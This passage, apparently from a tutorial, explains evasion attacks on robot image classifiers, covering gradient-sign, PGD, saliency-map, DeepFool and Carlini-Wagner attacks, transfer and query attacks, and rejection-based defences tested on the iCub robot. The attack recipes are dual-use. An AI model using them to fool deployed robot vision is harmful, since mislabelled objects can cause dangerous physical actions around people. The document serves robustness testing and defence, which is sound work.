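# Evasion attacks on image classifiers in robots, and two defences: defensive distillation and detectors on layer activations

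## The image classifier in a robot and the attack on it

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture, choosing from a fixed list. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. An evasion attack makes the trained classifier output a wrong name by changing only the picture. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation, whether it covers all the pixels or just a patch. The perturbation can be too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture whose altered copy looks identical to the human eye, but for which the network no longer outputs "panda".

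A robot's image classifier passes its label to the software that moves the arm or wheels, so a wrong label can cause a wrong movement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists cases in which perturbed images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* that the stakes are higher for robots than for purely virtual systems because robots have direct physical contact with people.

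### From the camera to the movement

Suppose a household robot has to put cups in a cupboard and detergent under the sink. Its camera takes a picture, and software finds the object and crops a square around it. In the iCub, the humanoid research robot that Melis and colleagues attacked, the crop is 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. These 49,152 values are the only information the classifier receives about the object.

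A neural network then transforms these numbers layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds an offset to each result and replaces every negative result with zero:

output = ReLU(A · input + b)

Here A is the table of weights, b is the list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training determines A and b. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. Early layers respond to simple shapes, and later layers respond to something closer to whole objects. In the iCub's network, the second-to-last layer outputs 4,096 activations, a much shorter description of the crop than its pixels.

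The last layer outputs one score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

If the logits are 4 for "cup", 2 for "plate" and 1 for "detergent", softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "cup". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label is always the class with the largest logit. This example uses ordinary softmax, with temperature T = 1; defensive distillation divides the logits by a larger T during training.

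*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses x for the image, Z(x) for the logits, F(x) for the probabilities and C(x) for the label. The iCub robot drops the softmax layer and instead passes the 4,096 activations to a set of linear classifiers, one for each known object, and picks the object with the highest score. This changes little for an attacker, because the scores still depend on the pixels.

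In the last step, the control software looks up the action for the classifier's label and moves the arm. It receives the label but not the picture. If the classifier has labelled a bottle of detergent "cup", the arm will carry the bottle to the cupboard without any mechanical fault, and nothing in the software's input will show that the label is wrong.

### What a gradient is

To change the label on purpose, an attacker needs to know which pixels matter and whether to raise or lower each one. The gradient of a score with respect to the input provides this information. It has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the score rises or falls when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

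Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the score for "cup" minus the score for "detergent" is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so an attacker who wants the classifier to choose "cup" brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second. Changing each pixel by 0.01 adds 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035 to the difference. In an image of 49,152 numbers, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

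The gradient is the same for every image in this toy classifier, but in a neural network it varies, so an attacker usually recomputes it after each step. This is routine because the software that computes gradients with respect to the weights during training can also compute them with respect to the pixels. For a two-part system like the iCub's, Melis and colleagues use the chain rule, multiplying the rate at which the score changes with the activations by the rate at which the activations change with the pixels.

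### Evasion and poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, after training is over, when the attacker controls only the inputs. In poisoning, the attacker interferes during the training stage by inserting or altering training examples, or by tampering with the model itself, so that the classifier learns something wrong. In this taxonomy, both can violate integrity, which means that the system produces the outputs the attacker wants instead of the right ones. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the trained classifier.

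The distinction is slightly less clear in a robot that keeps learning at home. The iCub asks a human teacher whether its label was right and updates its classifier with the answer. Melis and colleagues note that a malicious teacher could therefore poison the classifier with a few wrong labels. Showing the same robot a doctored bottle would be evasion.

The 2025 taxonomy is NIST's current final edition. A new draft with the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December.

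### Measuring the size of a perturbation

With no limit on the change, evasion is trivial: an attacker could replace the picture of the bottle with a picture of a cup. Tests therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and measure it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. Three norms dominate the literature:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
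- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

As an example, we can compare two ways of altering three grey pixels with brightnesses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Altered image | Changes | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
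| 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 | +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 | 3 | about 0.35 | 0.2 |

The upper change is smaller by L0 but larger by the other two norms. A claim that a classifier withstands "small" perturbations therefore means little unless the norm is specified. A sticker on a bottle has a low L0, because most of the picture stays the same, but its L-infinity may be close to the maximum. A faint haze over the whole picture has a high L0 and a low L-infinity.

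Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they use them largely because earlier work did. Comparing perturbation sizes across papers also requires checking the pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, and the L2 or L-infinity norm of the same perturbation is 255 times larger on the second scale.

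### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the particular label the attacker picked. For the household robot, any label other than "detergent" for a bottle of detergent would satisfy an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack might require the label "cup", which is harder to achieve. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call targeted attacks error-specific and untargeted ones error-generic, because older security research already used "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or set of samples.

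Attackers also choose how far past the boundary between two classes to move an image. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses this boundary by moving the boundary slightly. They advise an attacker to use the full amount of change allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Having a robot act only on high-probability classifications may therefore not protect it, because a well-made adversarial example can also have a high probability.

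Then there is knowledge, and here two scales are easy to confuse. One concerns the classifier. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of it, weights included; in a black-box attack the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs; gray-box covers everything between. The other scale concerns the defence, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give it three levels:

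- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence and attacks the bare classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of defence is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters as well and can compute gradients through classifier and defence together.

An attacker with "zero knowledge" on this scale may still have a complete copy of the classifier, whereas Biggio and Roli use the term for a black-box attacker. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

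A tester can also use the three levels of attacker knowledge to decide the order of attacks. The first is a strong attack by someone unaware of the defence, and a defence that fails against it needs no further testing. The second is an attack with perfect knowledge, and a defence that withstands it will also withstand the same attack from someone who knows less. The limited-knowledge attack is worth running only if the defence withstands the first attack and fails against the second. An attacker with limited knowledge trains a substitute model and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another. A good substitute may need little training data. Biggio and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors trained on 500 files, and with substitutes trained on only 100, their attacks succeeded almost as often as with full knowledge.

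Outside the laboratory, attackers may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

### The test images

Four collections of images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
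- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as truck and airplane.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs, and the usual task has 1,000 classes.
- iCubWorld28 holds about 20,000 crops recorded by the iCub on four days, showing 28 objects: seven kinds, such as cups and plates, with four specimens of each. A reduced version, iCubWorld7, keeps one specimen per kind.

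MNIST is the easiest of the datasets to work with and the least like a robot's view of a kitchen. Carlini and Wagner (2017) warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because MNIST's security properties appear to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

### Where the attack comes from

Two groups arrived at gradient-based evasion independently in 2013. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security. They altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one, and they got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label, and made AlexNet, the ImageNet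 network whose design the iCub also uses, output "ostrich" for a series of unrelated photographs. The typical change per pixel value was below one hundredth of the brightness scale. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while with random noise about sixteen times stronger, which made the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. Some of these images also misled networks trained on entirely different data. Biggio and Roli object to histories that start with this work, because other researchers had already got spam past linear filters in 2004 by changing a few words.

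Defensive distillation tries to make the label harder to change, and a layer-activation detector tries to notice that someone has changed the image.

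## Computing a perturbation that changes the label

A linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results, shows how quickly tiny changes add up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Take the iCub's crop, with its 49,152 values between 0 and 1, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker moves every value by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store. If each value goes up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, every change adds 0.01/255 to the score, and the total is

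49,152 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.93

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 222:

222 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.009

Both perturbations have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and nobody would notice either, but the first changes the score 222 times as much. If the score is one logit's lead over another, a change of 1.93 is large. In the earlier example, "cup" led "plate" by 2, so moving each value by two steps of 1/255 would reverse their order.

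*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a linear account of adversarial examples. If an attacker can change each of n pixel values by up to ε, and the weights have average size m, a linear model's score can change by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, so the attacker can change the score more on a larger image. Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts such as ReLU because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this makes them vulnerable in the same way. The account also explains why random noise has so little effect. When they trained a network on images with random noise, it still mislabelled 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

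### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If all the weights above were positive and every pixel value were 0.5, the score would be about 246, and a change of 1.93 would be less than 1% of it. As long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of the change to the score doesn't depend on the size of the image.

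They checked this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels gave the attacker over 50 times as many pixels, but the classifier's error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the digits had an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

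They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker who follows its gradient can only turn the black half grey and then white, when the image really belongs to the other class.

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose an image has just two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 for cups and −1 for detergent, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier could label images by the sign of x₁ or by the sign of x₁ + 100x₂, and either would label every real image correctly. To change a cup's label, an attacker must lower x₁ by more than 1 under the first score, but can lower x₂ by just over 0.01 under the second. The second score's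 boundary between the classes is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so it runs very close to every image.

A tilt like this barely affects ordinary accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

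They attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. A classifier with a penalty on complicated solutions stayed close to the ideal boundary. Without the penalty, the classifier labelled all the training images correctly, including the noise, by tilting its boundary almost 90 degrees, and barely visible perturbations then fooled it. They suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem, but said they didn't know how to prevent it there.

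### What later work made of the dispute

Neither account has fully held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear one directly. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, with a constant gradient within each piece, so the researchers could count the pieces crossed by the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by over 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

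However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because the first comes from comparing whole gradients, and the second from tracking one logit along one path.

Overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples either. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights, which have no training data to overfit. They proved that in most such networks whose layers get steadily narrower, most inputs have an adversarial example at an L2 distance of at most a constant times the input's length divided by √n, and that gradient descent finds it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) gives some support to the idea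 of a tilt, though. It shows that when all the training data lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space, the trained network can have large gradients perpendicular to it.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the most useful measurements for someone testing a classifier. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinary network the perturbation was still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. This contradicts the early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in scattered pockets, and it means an attacker doesn't need to hit an exact spot. Adversarial training (training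 on adversarial examples with their correct labels) moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that there is still no consensus on why small perturbations change the label. They hypothesize that the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in far more directions than the images people would assign to it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, compared with around 20 for natural images. If so, almost any image is close to one that the network would confidently assign to almost any other class. They also note that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps beat attacks with one.

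### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L(x, y) = −log(probability of label y)

An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear account, does this in one step:

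x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. The perturbation, which changes each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, is visible, but people can still read the digits.

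The method needs only one gradient per image, so a tester can quickly run it on thousands of images to check that the test code works and to identify a classifier with no resistance. If the attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because the gradient describes the loss near the original image, and a full step of ε may reach a point where the gradient is quite different.

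### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Π also keeps every value between 0 and 1. Suppose a value starts at 0.5, ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. After four upward steps the value reaches about 0.531, and a fifth upward step has no effect. The value can still decrease if the gradient changes sign.

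In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from a random point within the budget and repeated it from other points. They ran 100,000 searches for each of five images and found that the searches ended at points far apart but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

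PGD is the natural choice for measuring how many images keep their correct label under a fixed limit on perturbation size. The experiment also suggests checking that the loss levels off before the search stops and that different starting points lead to similar final losses. If the loss is still climbing, the attack needs more steps. The failure of even a well-run PGD attack is not proof that the classifier is safe. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. PGD can also fail because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples.

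### A few pixels: the saliency-map attack

Both gradient-sign attacks usually change every pixel. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), tries to change as few as possible. For a target class t, it computes two numbers for each pixel i:

a = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target's probability rises with the pixel

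b = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j, the same rate for all the other classes together

The pixel's saliency is a · |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise. The attack changes the pixel with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, recomputes every pixel's saliency, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels. This version brightens pixels, and reversing both sign conditions gives the rule for darkening them. Since probabilities add up to 1, b is −a, so the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The two conditions are separate only when the attack uses logits instead of probabilities.

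In practice, JSMA picks pixels in pairs, and Carlini and Wagner found that its success rate drops sharply if it doesn't. Using pairs also makes it slow, because an iCub crop has about 1.2 billion pairs of values to consider at every step. Carlini and Wagner couldn't run the attack on ImageNet photographs.

JSMA is useful for questions about L0 budgets, such as how many pixels in a small image can be altered before the classifier changes its label. The pixels it picks can lie anywhere in the image, so it is a poor guide to sticker attacks, which alter one connected patch. Because it picks pixels greedily, it can fail even when some small set of pixels would work.

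### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

PGD searches within a budget, but a tester may also want to know how large the budget has to be. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), estimates the L2 distance from an image to the nearest boundary. It treats the classifier as linear at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats until the real label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the steps. For every other class k, the distance to its boundary with the current class 0 is about

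|fₖ(x) − f₀(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f₀(x)‖₂

where f is the score of each class. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance. With w as the difference between the two gradients, it then adds

(|fₖ(x) − f₀(x)| / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how this differs from the other attacks. Its score for "cup" minus its score for "detergent" is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. An image with the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.35 gets −0.525, so its label is "detergent". Each of these changes brings it exactly to the boundary:

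| Method | Changes | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single pixel, as in JSMA | +0.2625, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| DeepFool | +0.2, −0.1, +0.05 | 3 | 0.229 | 0.2 |
| Fast gradient sign | +0.15, −0.15, +0.15 | 3 | 0.260 | 0.15 |

If the gradient is constant, each method finds the smallest perturbation, measured by its own norm, that changes the label. This does not hold in a real network, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

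DeepFool is fast and gives a distance for every image, so it is useful for finding the images closest to a boundary. It can't target a particular label. Its distances can also be too large. On ImageNet they averaged 0.91, while Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples at 0.32. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later attack of the same type, which adds random restarts close to the original image to search more of the space around it.

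### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also look for the smallest change, but for a chosen target label t. Their L2 attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The second measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target, using the logits Z:

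f(x′) = max(largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ; −κ)

If the logits are 4 for "cup", 2 for "plate" and 1 for "detergent", and the target is "detergent", then f is 4 − 1 = 3. The value of f falls as the "detergent" logit approaches the largest of the other logits, and reaches 0 when the two are equal.

The confidence setting κ determines where f stops falling. At κ = 0, f stops at the tie, so changing the image further does not lower it. At κ = 5, f keeps falling until "detergent" leads every other class by 5, which makes "detergent" at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as any of them. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation but moves the image further past the boundary.

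The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged and keeps the old label. If it is too large, the search puts too much weight on reaching the target and changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the search about 20 times per image, adjusting c each time to approach the smallest value that works.

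Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of f. One used the same margin as above but with probabilities in place of logits. For random targets on MNIST, it succeeded 44% of the time, while the logit version succeeded every time. The difference comes from softmax. As the image moves towards the target, the target's logit rises steadily, but its probability hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. For a loss based on probabilities, they measured gradients of about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient grows. Defensive distillation makes the gradients near the original image much smaller still.

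The versions for the other two norms build on the same idea. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the L2 attack can't succeed by changing only the remaining pixels. The L-infinity attack penalises only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared the attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images per dataset. They let each attack use as large a perturbation as it needed. The results below are for targets picked at random, and the perturbation sizes are averages over the successful attempts.

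| Attack | Norm | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 size | ImageNet success | ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 51% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.064 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 100% | 0.014 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 100% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 |
| JSMA on logits | L0 | 100% | 58 | 0% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 410 |
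| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 100% | 0.33 | 100% | 0.96 |

A tester who used only the fast gradient sign method would have concluded that the CIFAR-10 network withstood half of the attacks, when it withstood none. Most of that gap comes from taking one step instead of many, since the iterative version also reached a 100% success rate. The Carlini-Wagner attack's main advantage over other iterative attacks is that it finds smaller perturbations, especially in the L0 and L2 norms.

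The attack is the best of these for measuring how close a particular wrong label is. It is slower than earlier attacks, often by a factor of 10 to 100, but still took no more than a few minutes per image. The distance it finds is an upper bound, because a closer adversarial example may exist. If the attack fails, the search may have got stuck, so Carlini and Wagner suggest several random starting points.

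### Rounding to whole pixel values

All these attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 0.001 to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 raises it by about a quarter of a level, and saving the file rounds the pixel back to its original value. An attack that works on the image in memory can therefore fail once the image is saved.

Rounding matters more as attacks find smaller perturbations. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels, so rounding hardly affects it. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack produced perturbations with an average norm of 0.32 on images of 268,203 values. Spread evenly, such a perturbation would change each value by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would erase it. When rounding undoes the attack, they change one pixel value at a time until it works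 again, and this never failed. Their success rates count only images with whole pixel values. A tester should likewise save the image and reload it before recording the label.

### Attacks without the weights

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has the classifier's weights. An attacker without them can run any of these attacks on a substitute classifier and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target.

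According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this works because a perturbation only has to be large enough and point broadly the same way as the second classifier's gradient, and classifiers that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights. To test this, they gave a simple linear classifier adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a classifier that responds only to images close to stored templates and so behaves much less linearly. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

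Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest direct attacks and over 64% against transferred ones. An attacker who has a classifier's weights may therefore fool it even if it resists transferred examples.

An attacker who can submit images to the classifier and read its scores can also estimate the gradient by slightly changing pixel values one at a time and noting how the score changes. For an iCub crop, each gradient takes 49,153 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel value. At ten queries a second, that is over 80 minutes for one step of PGD. Practical query attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and keeping the changes that help. Limiting queries slows these attacks but doesn't make the classifier more robust.

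Both kinds of attack are worth running even when the tester has the weights. Neither uses the gradients of the classifier under test, so if one succeeds where PGD fails, gradient masking is the likely explanation.

### AutoAttack, the standard suite

A defence can look strong simply because the attack used to test it was badly tuned. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is a fixed set of four attacks meant to work without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses only queries to the classifier. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

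The result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels no attack in the suite can change within the budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a standard network that labels 94.78% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack for its scores, and Salvatore and colleagues still relied on it in March 2026.

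The robust accuracy reported by RobustBench is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may be found later. It also counts any wrong label as a success for the attack, so a tester who wants to know whether a robot could mistake detergent for a cup still needs a targeted attack such as PGD or Carlini-Wagner. AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so testing a system with a detector requires an attack that fools both.

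## Testing a robot, on stored images and through its camera

A tester can start without moving the robot, by altering pictures its camera has already taken and giving them to the classifier. Melis and colleagues did this with the iCub, in the first study to attack a robot's deep-learning vision system. Their study is a useful model for testing other robots, partly because they also found out why their own defence stopped working.

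### The iCub on stored images

The iCub has too little computing power to retrain a deep network whenever its teacher shows it a new object. The robot therefore keeps the ImageNet-trained network fixed and feeds the 4,096 activations from a layer called fc7 into a small classifier. Only this classifier is trained on the household objects, and the robot can update it quickly.

Melis and colleagues used support vector machines (SVMs) for this classifier, one per object. Each SVM separates its object from all the others. They took 100 images per object, or 2,800 for the full set of 28 objects and 700 for the reduced set of seven. They included the reduced set because the iCub has difficulty distinguishing one cup from another even without an attack.

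Their attack changes the margin between one object's score and the highest score among the other objects, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does with logits. The untargeted version lowers the correct object's margin, and the targeted version raises the margin of a chosen wrong object. Both use projected gradient descent with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm, and they perturb the image up to that limit instead of stopping at the decision boundary.

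The researchers repeated this with increasingly large budgets and plotted accuracy against the budget. A linear SVM and a more flexible kind, the RBF SVM, lost accuracy at about the same rate. In one targeted example, a barely visible perturbation made the classifier label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup.

### Rejecting images unlike the training data

The study's defence is a rejection rule. The robot accepts the highest-scoring object only if its score is above zero. Otherwise it treats the image as manipulated or as a new object, and can ask its teacher for the label.

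This rule needs a score that falls as an image gets less like the training data. A linear SVM's score instead keeps growing with distance from the boundary, even where there are no training images. An RBF SVM compares a new image's activations with those of stored training images, and each comparison counts for less as the distance between them grows.

A toy version with a single activation z shows the effect. Suppose cups have z = 1 and detergent has z = −1, and the scores are

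cup score = e^(−(z − 1)²) − e^(−(z + 1)²) − 0.3

detergent score = e^(−(z + 1)²) − e^(−(z − 1)²) − 0.3

| z | Cup score | Detergent score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.28 | 0.68 | detergent |
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | rejected |
| 1 | 0.68 | −1.28 | cup |
| 10 | −0.30 | −0.30 | rejected |

A linear classifier that used z itself as the cup score would label the last image "cup" and give it ten times the score of a real cup. The RBF version rejects the image because it resembles nothing in the training data.

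The table also shows that the rule can fail when the attacker can move z further. An attacker who starts with detergent at z = −1 and can move z by only 1 reaches 0, where the robot rejects the image. One who can move z by 2 reaches 1, among the cups, and the robot accepts the wrong label.

In most of the iCub tests, accuracy fell more slowly with the rejection rule than without it, and at very small budgets it rose. Melis and colleagues think that slight changes push the activations into empty regions, where the rule catches them. Larger changes gradually move the activations into the region of another object, where they resemble the activations of any other image of that object.

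The researchers also tested a stricter threshold, raised until each SVM missed another 5% of the images of its own object. The classifier then withstood considerably larger perturbations, but the robot also rejected more ordinary images.

### Why small changes to the pixels move the activations so far

To find out why the rule fails, Melis and colleagues changed each training image in two ways, once with random noise and once with an adversarial perturbation. Both changes had an L2 norm of 10. They then measured how far each one had moved the 4,096 activations:

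| Change to the image | L2 distance in pixels | Average L2 distance in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 10 | 2.386 |

The adversarial perturbation moved the activations more than 100 times as far. The fixed network is therefore very stable in most directions but very unstable in a few, which the attacker finds by following the gradient.

So improving the small classifier alone can't solve the problem. Once the activations of a doctored bottle match those of a cup, no rule based only on those activations can tell the two apart. The researchers suggest training the network itself so that small changes in the pixels cause only small changes in the activations. The robot's owner would then lose the convenience of a ready-made network.

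The study describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale, a perturbation with a norm of 10, spread evenly over 49,152 values, changes each one by about 0.045 of a brightness level, which rounding would erase when the image is saved. The figures show how the network responds to tiny changes, but such an attack might not survive in an image file.

### Deep neural rejection

An image whose activations resemble a cup's in the last layers may still have unusual activations in earlier ones. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to extend the iCub rule. Five of the six people who wrote the iCub study also worked on this paper.

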